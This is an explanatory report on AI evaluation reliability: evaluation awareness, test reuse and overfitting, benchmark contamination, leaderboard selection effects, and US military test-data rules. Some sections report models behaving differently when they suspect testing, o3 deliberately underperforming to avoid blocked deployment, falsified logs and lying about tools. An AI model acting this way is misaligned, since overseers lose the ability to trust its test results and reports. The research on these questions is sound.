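Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests, 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real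 conversations that it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The second measure therefore used the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018 percent of samples. The third measure was metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work. It appeared in 62 to 76 percent of samples from alignment tests and 0.12 percent of samples from real use.

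Some of this awareness develops during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3, one of the company's reasoning models, early in its training, when OpenAI was rewarding it for solving difficult tasks and had not yet begun safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started calling everything an alignment test.

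A similar pattern appears in OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes versions from every stage of training. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the model voiced awareness of being tested in about 1 percent of cases during its initial training on text. The rate rose when the developers trained it on example answers, fell sharply when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again when they rewarded it for solving problems with checkable solutions. About three more weeks of this last stage roughly doubled the rate.

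Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 percent for earlier models, but that Claude Mythos acted as if it recognised tests without any sign in its chain of thought. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most of the open-weight models it examined, which anyone can download and inspect. Yet *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the difference between tests and real use could be detected in the internal activity of such models, even when their answers were close to guessing. A low count of voiced awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model mistakes a test for real use.

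### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often a model took covert actions by adding statements about being tested to its chain of thought, or removing them. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 using steering, a technique that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. When the company suppressed activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. If the model had behaved well partly because the scenarios looked fake, its scores without steering were too favourable.

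Other studies found little effect or the opposite effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent, meaning a difference between how readily they complied when they appeared to be observed and when they didn't. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model saying it was being tested had a limited effect on its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, attempts to make a model produce harmful content succeeded more often when researchers steered it towards treating its situation as a test, and the model became safer when they steered it towards treating the situation as real use.

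These results may conflict because a model that recognises a test can draw different conclusions about what the tester wants. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated the two most common conclusions in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A single rate of awareness combines both kinds of reasoning, so it cannot be used to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

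In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 seems to have misbehaved more because it recognised that it was being tested. The testers told o3 that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, then checked whether it deliberately did badly. Between the early training stage and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples, and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that concern about the consequences for deployment appears to have partly motivated the released model's misbehaviour. Ordinary requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet, give the model no such incentive, so the 10.8 percent rate would be a poor forecast of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

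Steering experiments are also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the internal activity associated with recognising a test can overlap with the activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Suppressing test recognition may therefore weaken refusal too. The model would then mention tests less often and misbehave more, even if its belief about being tested had no influence on its behaviour.

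Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, reduced this problem by choosing a harmless behaviour. They trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data in a program, more often in tests than in real use. When they steered the model with a method derived from its original version, it wrote code in tests as it would in use. The researchers knew the correct result because they had created the difference themselves, whereas nobody knows the correct result for a commercial model before release.

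The uncertainty remains even when a test result improves greatly. In another OpenAI test, which pushes a model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between an early stage of o3's training and its release, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop mentioning oversight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to see inside models, because tests that examine only inputs and outputs are becoming less reliable for behaviour such as deception.

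### Are pre-release tests useless?

Despite these failures, pre-release tests are still worth running alongside monitoring after release, because they can give developers useful warnings. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor, and a developer with that forecast could have fixed the problem or warned users. Even in the GPT-4o tests, expert testers gave OpenAI a useful warning, which it overruled.

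Rankings of models based on artificial scenarios can also match rankings based on real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as false statements and excessive compliance, rather than the rare, serious failures it was built to find. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about those failures. Also, neither ranking measures behaviour after release.

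Replaying ordinary conversations will probably not reveal whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so OpenAI presents its method as a supplement to adversarial testing and red-teaming.

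## What happens to a test when it is used again?

A good pre-release test is expensive to write, so developers reuse it on successive versions of a model. Each use can make later scores less reliable, even if no test item enters the training data.

Suppose Tern's company builds 20 candidates for its third version and plans to release whichever fails least often on the 2,000 hard prompts. All 20 fail on 3 percent of prompts of this kind, but each fails on different ones. Their failure counts will vary around 60 by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 46. The company would then report a failure rate of 2.3 percent for the winner, but on 2,000 new prompts of the same kind, the winner would fail about 60 times.

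The error can grow if the engineers make 20 variations of the winner, test them and keep the best again. Some of the changes they keep make Tern safer, but others only improve its score on these 2,000 prompts, and the engineers cannot tell from the scores which are which. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each choice depends on earlier results and the model comes to fit the peculiarities of one set of data.

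Reading the failures has a similar effect. If engineers notice that Tern confuses pounds with kilograms and add a warning to the system prompt, they have fixed a real fault. But the test still has many prompts about pounds and kilograms, and none about the traps its writers never thought of. The score will therefore probably improve more than Tern's safety.

### How quickly the error can grow

Suppose a test has *n* items, drawn at random from the population that matters, and a developer asks for *k* scores on it. Each request for a score is a query. If the developer chose all *k* versions before seeing any result, the chance that a given score is wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), and the chance that at least one of the *k* scores is wrong by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total to 5 percent and solving for *ε* gives:

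*ε* = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 items and 1,000 versions, every score is within 2.3 percentage points of its true value, with 95 percent confidence. Testing 10,000 versions raises the margin only to 2.5 points. Apart from constants, the error grows as √((log *k*)/*n*), where *k* is the number of versions and *n* is the number of items.

The guarantee is much weaker if the developer chooses versions based on earlier scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst-case error as √(*k*/*n*), again ignoring constants. For the same 10,000 items and 1,000 queries, this is about 0.32, compared with 0.03 for versions chosen in advance.

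A simple way of cheating shows where the larger error comes from. A cheat who knows none of the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and learns only the score of each. About half score slightly above 50 percent. The cheat reverses every answer on the others, which puts them slightly above 50 percent too, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. The small advantages add up, so the final sheet scores about 60 percent, although the same method would get 50 percent on new questions. Only the final sheet depended on earlier scores. Feldman and colleagues note that their own version of this attack produces something close to what common techniques for combining models produce, so an honest developer can benefit from the same effect.

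Reusing a test set can mislead even an analyst who seems careful. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random. Half the records formed a training set and half a holdout set, data kept back for testing. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those that also correlated in the holdout set, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50 percent because the numbers were unrelated to the labels. By checking each correlation on the holdout set, the analyst had selected those that appeared in both sets by chance.

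### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test safely by revealing less about it. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can query the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, the program calculates the result on both sets. If the two results differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment), it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

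The program also adds a little noise to the threshold. Together these measures ensure that no single holdout record has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This prevents the analyst from learning about individual records and tailoring a model to them. In the coin-toss experiment, the analyst using Thresholdout received an accurate estimate of the classifier's performance.

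According to Feldman and colleagues, methods of this kind reduce the worst-case error from √(*k*/*n*) to roughly *k*^(1/4)/√*n*. For a test of 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, the three rates are:

| Queries | Versions fixed in advance | Versions chosen from earlier scores | The same, with a reusable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

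The proof's formula, however, requires about 17 million holdout items to keep 1,000 answers within ten percentage points of the truth with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 items and much less noise. A company that used similar settings would be relying more on experience than on the theorem.

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, suggests a simpler method for competitions, in which the leaderboard changes only when a competitor's entry is significantly better than their previous best. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) shows that this leaderboard can still overfit severely if the test sample is small.

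### Why image tests survived years of reuse

The best-known tests in machine learning have not become useless, as they would have long ago if the worst case were typical. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the original sources, copied the original labelling procedures and tested a wide range of old and new models.

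Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These drops don't fit the pattern expected from a decade of overfitting, which should have affected the most recent models most because they had benefited most from earlier results. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points while the weakest lost 12.5, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

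On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, competitors see a public leaderboard scored on one part of the test data. The final ranking, or private leaderboard, uses another part that stays hidden until the end. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest about detecting the Higgs boson, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because entries sometimes overfitted the public ones.

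In another contest, to predict the quality of photographs, Blum and Hardt found no overfitting among the top 50 entries. These entries did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, which Blum and Hardt attribute to a few more hard examples in the public set. But they chose the 50 by private score, which favours entries that were lucky on the private data, so the comparison may hide some overfitting.

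Researchers have several explanations for why reusing a test has usually done so little damage. Feldman and colleagues point to the number of possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a score reveals much less about each answer than it would on a yes-or-no test. Their best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries, and it was too sophisticated for anyone to carry out by accident.

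Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. The two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If all the candidates get lucky on the same images, picking the top scorer inflates the score only slightly. Tern's 20 candidates would probably resemble one another too, so the winner's count would be closer to 60 than I estimated by assuming unrelated failures. Mania and colleagues add that developers may ignore results that do not beat the previous best, and may be unable to use what they learned long ago. They expect several of these explanations to apply together.

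Safety tests may have less of this protection. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, while a safety test may have only a few hundred prompts. The right response is often either to help or to refuse, which is close to the yes-or-no case. Developers who run their own tests also see every transcript, so they learn far more than they would from a score alone.

### When the items enter the training data

Developers train language models on text collected from across the internet, where other people discuss and copy tests. If a model learns from test items, the test is contaminated. This problem, which mostly did not affect image classifiers, can ruin a test before a developer has run it.

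*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways test questions can get into training data. A web crawler may copy the test files. Blog posts and teaching materials may explain the solutions. Sets of example answers used in later training may include similar questions, and some developers deliberately add test items to get a better score. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases and translations preserve the structure of the questions.

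Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged over 90 percent of the examples in some tests as contaminated when it evaluated GPT-3 in 2020. Meta's figure for Llama 2 was over 16 percent of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A model may have seen a passage without learning the answer, so overlap alone does not prove that a score is too high. But *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) in which even limited contamination inflated scores significantly, and larger models benefited more. Contamination can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores, whereas models kept their ranking in the image tests that Recht and colleagues rebuilt.

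A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 public software projects. The model has to write a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and recommended that other developers do the same.

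OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), mostly hidden tests that required details the problem never mentioned. Those 82 problems made up about 16 percent of the whole set. If nobody could solve them without knowing the details in advance, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent.

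GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, a hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem did not specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software project had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1. The flawed question thus gave an advantage to a model that had seen the answer, and this advantage counted as programming ability in the score.

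OpenAI looked for contamination in three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The audit gives convincing examples but does not report what share of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so its results cannot be used to correct the scores.

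OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Within eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI has since audited those tasks too.

### Can a constant supply of new questions prevent overfitting?

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, seems well protected from both problems. Visitors write their own prompts, compare two unnamed models' replies and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. New prompts arrive every day, so no developer can memorise the test in advance.

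*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers could still overfit to Chatbot Arena. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let developers publish only the score of the variant they chose. This is the same selection effect as with Tern's 20 candidates. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The paper disclosed that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

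Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that error. Arena's stronger objection is that the benefit is small. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would mean winning about 52 percent of comparisons with an equally good model, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated larger gains, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena says the size of the simulated gains depends on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

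Arena is probably right that fresh votes correct this kind of luck, provided that the published score is not based on the votes used to select the winner. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately, but the score of a model tested this way remains preliminary until it has received enough votes after release.

Fresh votes do not help if developers train on the site's data, because its visitors tend to ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. They also trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training data. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, these versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons with a model from Meta. The versions trained on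 Arena data scored slightly lower on MMLU, so the improvement did not extend to general knowledge.

Arena objects that this experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, not live votes. Singh and colleagues also infer, but do not demonstrate, that developers train on such data. Doing so would not break any rule, however, and Arena states that it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. The next month's visitors may then favor a model because it has learned their habits. Such a model is useful to them, but their votes are weak evidence of how useful it would be to anyone else.

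### Train on a failure or test with it?

A developer faces a similar choice with data from deployment monitoring. Suppose Tern's company has confirmed 200 dangerous replies in real conversations. Its engineers can train the next version on them, so that it avoids the same mistakes, or keep them as test items to see whether it is safer. If they train on all 200, they can no longer use them to judge the next version, but if they keep all 200 for testing, customers may suffer from mistakes the engineers knew how to correct.

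The company can divide the conversations, for example by using 150 for training and 50 for testing. It should decide the split before anyone studies them, and keep similar ones together. Otherwise one person's question about a drug could be in the training set and another person's question about the same drug in the test set, and the test would partly measure memory. Similar questions are common. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from about 197,000 Arena conversations, the number of prompts fell by an average of 20 percent.

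A test of 50 items is also imprecise. Even if the next version passes them all, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 6 percent by the rule of three. The company might therefore prefer to train on the known failures and write new test prompts about the same dangers, as long as the writers do not just paraphrase the training examples.

A test built from past failures can make a new model look better than it is, even if those failures stay out of training. Suppose users send Tern 1,000 prompts, each with a one in ten chance of producing a dangerous reply. About 100 will produce one, and the company turns those 100 into a test. If it runs the same version of Tern on them again, only about ten will produce a dangerous reply. Failures will seem to have fallen by 90 percent, even though Tern hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, the company has to run the old and new versions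 on the test several times each and compare the results.

Developers can train a model on an item that was first used in a test, and the earlier results remain valid evidence about the versions tested before that training. The item cannot then return to the test, because every later version may have learned from it. Engineers can still run old items to check that an update has not undone a fix, but they should not count the passes as evidence of a low failure rate.

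### Protecting a test, and what it costs

The most direct protection is to write new items for each round. This is slow and expensive, particularly if experts have to write the items and grade the replies. OpenAI had experts do both for GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and describes the method as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. New items also make it harder to compare rounds. The 11-point fall on the rebuilt ImageNet might have looked like a decline in the models if Recht and colleagues had tested only the newest ones. To compare rounds, Tern's company would have to keep its old versions and run them on each new set of prompts.

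A developer or outside evaluator can also keep a set of items secret, as Kaggle does with its private leaderboards and US military rules require for AI. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Experts needed several rounds of review to discover the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, even though anybody could inspect its problems. Secrecy can also end with the first test, because when an outsider tests a model over the internet, the prompts usually pass through the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. For tests that must be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help developers find the files and exclude them from training. Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and people who copy the questions elsewhere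 may leave the strings out.

Limiting the number of queries, or reporting only a pass or a fail, keeps a test useful for longer. But an engineer who learns only that Tern failed does not know what to fix. The company could keep two sets of dose prompts, written in the same way. Engineers could read the failures from the first set, while staff outside the engineering team would run the second set only before a release. Poor results on the second set after good results on the first would suggest overfitting. If the engineers then read the failures from the second set, it also becomes a development tool, and the company needs a third set.

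Developers eventually have to retire a test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, moving the old one into the data developers use to choose between versions. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and by then developers across the industry were reporting scores on it. A company that has spent years advertising its progress on a test has little reason to retire it while the scores are still rising.

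## What do US military rules say about reusing test data and about who may test?

A company that builds a weapon tests it many times before any soldier uses it. These tests are expensive, so the officials who later judge whether the weapon works in combat would like to use the results. But they have reason to be wary, because the company wants to sell the weapon and chose the test conditions. The US Defense Department has detailed rules about using such data and about who may judge them. A December 2024 manual applies these rules to systems that contain AI, but not to chatbots or other generative AI.

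### Developmental, operational and integrated tests

Suppose the Army wants to buy a small reconnaissance drone. Its software finds vehicles in the video and labels each as a tank, truck or car. The contractor, the company that builds the drone, flies it over parked vehicles and discovers that the software mistakes trucks for tanks when the sun is low. The engineers correct the fault and fly again. Government testers do the same kind of work in developmental tests.

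In an operational test, ordinary soldiers fly the drone. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Roughly, the drone is effective if a unit can carry out its missions with it, and suitable if the unit can keep it working with the training, spare parts and transport available in the field.

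The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for these tests. Each military department has an operational test agency, which plans and runs the tests. The agency reports to the head of its service, not to the programme manager, who is responsible for developing the weapon and supporting it once it is in use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official above the agencies, approves the test plans for the most important weapons and reports on the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

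Keeping developmental and operational tests entirely separate would be wasteful, because the drone might fly the same route twice, once for the engineers and once for the operational testers. In an integrated test, the operational testers collect data they need from a contractor or developmental test, which keeps its original purpose. For example, if the engineers want to measure how sharp the camera's picture is at different heights, the operational testers could ask them to put camouflage nets over half the vehicles and let soldiers fly some of the passes, and the engineers would still get their measurements.

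### How test data qualify for reuse

The Department of Defense's instruction requires operational testers to write a test concept before they start collecting integrated data. The concept includes a design for the final operational test and identifies which contractor and developmental events, and which measurements from them, could meet some of that test's objectives. It also sets out a formal process and criteria for deciding which data to accept. For example, if the contractor and the Army's engineers plan 400 passes over vehicles on ten days, and the operational testers want to use some of the data, the concept has to identify which passes and measurements could be used.

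Naming the events in advance makes it harder to pick favourable results. Suppose the drone finds 80 percent of the vehicles overall, but its daily score varies from 65 to 94 percent, and its best five days average 87 percent. Someone who saw the scores before choosing which five days to count could report 87 percent without altering any records.

The instruction also directs testers to use all relevant data in their evaluation, so they can still learn from a flight that is not on the list of events. It is less clear whether such a flight could replace part of the operational test.

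The instruction requires criteria but lets the testers choose them. For the drone, the testers might require that a soldier was flying, that nobody had told the soldier where the vehicles were, and that the camera was the production model. Suppose the contractor's pilots flew 250 of the passes and soldiers flew 150. The testers could accept all 400 for measuring how far away the camera can show a truck clearly, but only the soldiers' 150 for measuring how often soldiers find one.

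A data authentication group also checks that data for the official analysis are complete, accurate, consistent and representative of how the system performed in the test conditions. It investigates anomalies and whether the test team collected and processed the data properly. For example, the group should notice if the drone's position recorder failed on 12 passes, leaving its distance from the vehicles unknown. Once data have passed, staff must mark them clearly, keep them apart from other data and leave them unchanged. An engineer who later thinks of a better way to filter the video can try it on a copy.

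The instruction also requires the records an analyst needs to reuse a result. Staff must note the conditions of each test, any departure from the plan and every step in processing the data. They must also describe each data field in plain English and name a person who can answer questions about the dataset. With these records, an analyst could discover that a developmental team stopped its test flights as soon as it found a fault, and correct for the bias.

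The testers' process must include a review of data already accepted, in case a later change to hardware or software has affected them. If the contractor updates the software that identifies trucks, the measurements of the camera are still good, but the 150 passes no longer show how often soldiers find vehicles with the current software. The testers could run the recorded video through the new version, much as OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model. However, the soldiers chose where to fly partly based on the old software's labels, so a replay cannot show where they would have flown with the new ones.

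Before the operational test, officials review all the earlier results and check whether they qualify for reuse. The operational test must then cover whatever the reused data do not. If every accepted pass took place in daylight and good weather, soldiers still have to fly the drone at night, in rain and against an enemy who jams its radio. If required data are lost, corrupted or missing afterwards, the test is incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement.

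Reused data can shrink the operational test but not eliminate it, because the instruction requires dedicated operational tests in addition to integrated ones. In the final test before full production, trained operators must use equipment that represents what the factory will make, in the field and under realistic combat conditions. Earlier trials with prototypes, called operational assessments, cannot replace this test for major weapons. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code also prohibits basing the required test solely on a computer simulation or a study of design documents.

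### Why the rules favour reuse

The Department of Defense directs operational testers to "maximize" their use of relevant contractor and developmental tests, and of training and military exercises. Programme managers must keep the data in a shared repository so that others can find and reuse it. The instruction also recommends statistical methods that combine evidence from successive phases of testing. One reason it gives is that realistic conditions early in a programme reveal problems while a redesign is still affordable. For example, the Army could fix a drone screen that soldiers cannot read in sunlight before the drone goes into mass production.

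The department therefore allows test data to be used beyond their original purpose. A flight that engineers made to find faults can count towards the evaluation of the drone if the operational testers, not the people who built it, judge that the conditions were suitable. The test agency and the Director's staff must also each analyse the available data independently rather than rely on the contractor's summary of the flights.

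This arrangement has weaknesses. The contractor still designs its own tests, and its choices affect the data even if it has no say in what the testers accept. A tester who has spent two years helping to plan those tests may also find it hard to conclude that the drone is a failure. The law keeps the Director at some distance from developmental testing, allowing the Director only to advise those who run it, but the test agencies work alongside the developers throughout the programme. Because the instruction sets no numerical standard for accepting data, testers who are short of time or money might accept flights they would otherwise have repeated. The main safeguard against this is a second analysis by people outside the programme, which requires enough staff.

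### Four kinds of dataset for military AI

AI software creates a further problem, because a developer can train it on the data that testers later use to judge it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a companion to the general instruction, distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the other data | May developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | May be real, synthetic or both | Yes |
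| Validation | Check learning and tune the model's settings | Same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Measure the abilities and limits of the finished model | May come from the same population | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Judge how the model performs in operations | No instance in common with the other three | No |

The shared test dataset lets developers and testers check that they are measuring the model in the same way. The independent test dataset provides evidence that the developer could not have prepared for. It must represent real operations and allow for false or faulty inputs. Some of its examples should resemble the training data and others should be new, to show whether the model can cope with changed conditions. For the drone, the new examples might include snow, a type of truck the contractor never photographed, and a wooden decoy.

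Under these rules, video from the integrated test's 400 passes cannot belong to the independent test dataset, because the contractor took part in the passes and probably has the video. This holds even if the testers accepted some passes under the general instruction. The passes can still supply evidence about the camera, the battery and the soldiers' workload. To test the recognition software on data the contractor has not seen, the testers must either use other video or arrange before an event that the contractor will not receive the recordings.

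The ban on common instances also allows near-duplicates. Two frames filmed a thirtieth of a second apart are different instances but almost the same picture, so the testers would do better to separate the data by flight or location.

Testers can only check for overlap if they know what the developer used. The manual therefore gives them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. It also has them work with the programme manager on contracts that provide access to the developer's computing environment, the trained model and the settings used in training. The developer, however, cannot inspect the testers' data. The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help choose and maintain the test datasets. Neither the instruction nor the manual defines how independent of the programme this agent must be.

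Under the manual, the independent dataset is expected to grow over time, which helps replace items that have lost their value through repeated use. But the manual doesn't limit how many versions of a model testers may try on the same data, so a developer who learns each score could still overfit to that data.

The manual is also inconsistent about which data to withhold. In its description of the four datasets, developers and testers share the test dataset, but paragraph 3.8.b requires the testers to "withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing. This paragraph probably refers to the independent test datasets, because hiding the shared ones would defeat their purpose. Still, a programme manager who relied on the definitions could give the contractor data that the testers meant to keep secret, and nobody could undo that. Paragraph 3.7.c is looser still, because it requires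 independent tests to include data "not used for training", which a developer could have used to tune the model's settings.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, as the drone's software does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. If the Army bought a chatbot like Tern to answer medics' questions, the general instruction would still require a realistic test with typical users, but the manual would not require the testers to keep a set of prompts hidden from the developer.

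### When does a system in service need another test?

The drone may become less accurate after the Army starts using it, for instance because an enemy paints its trucks differently. The Department of Defense's instruction requires the programme manager and the testers to agree on criteria that will trigger a new evaluation, such as the end of a fixed period or a substantial change in the mission or environment. Follow-on operational tests can also examine a modified system, a new threat or a loss of performance that users have noticed, and can check that engineers have corrected earlier faults. The instruction calls for a more flexible programme of such tests for AI and other software that changes quickly.

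For AI systems, the Department of Defense's manual also requires the test strategy to identify which measures will need reassessing after a change such as a new sensor or data source. The strategy must include a plan to monitor the system for changes that may require more testing. Testers must support ways to detect a shift in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version, or a safer mode, if the system performs badly.

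Under the instruction, triggers should be clear and quantifiable, and choosing one means balancing the ability to detect small changes against the risk of false alarms. Suppose the operational test found that the drone's software mislabels 10 percent of vehicles. Each month, soldiers check a random sample of 200 labels, and the Army orders a new test if at least 15 percent are wrong. If the true error rate is still 10 percent, this trigger will produce a false alarm about once in five years. If the rate has doubled to 20 percent, each monthly check has about a 97 percent chance of detecting the change. A 12 percent trigger would detect smaller changes, but it would also produce a false alarm about every fifth month, and each one could take soldiers and drones away from their work.

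In this scheme, monitoring data is mainly used to decide when to test again, but the rules allow some evidence from real use to count in an evaluation. The Secretary of Defense can waive a full live-fire test, in which testers attack a complete, combat-ready system with real weapons. Data from exercises and combat can then form part of the alternative evidence. For weapons that troops need urgently, the plan must include an assessment after the weapon is in use, so the Army could send a few drones to the front after a short test and finish evaluating them there.

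### Who may run an operational test?

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, as amended to 2021, bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the required operational test of a major weapon, except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. For example, if the contractor's technicians will repair drones at the front, they can also repair them during the test, because a test without them would be unrealistic. But they cannot help soldiers in ways that they would not in war. The general instruction applies a similar limit to military systems of all sizes.

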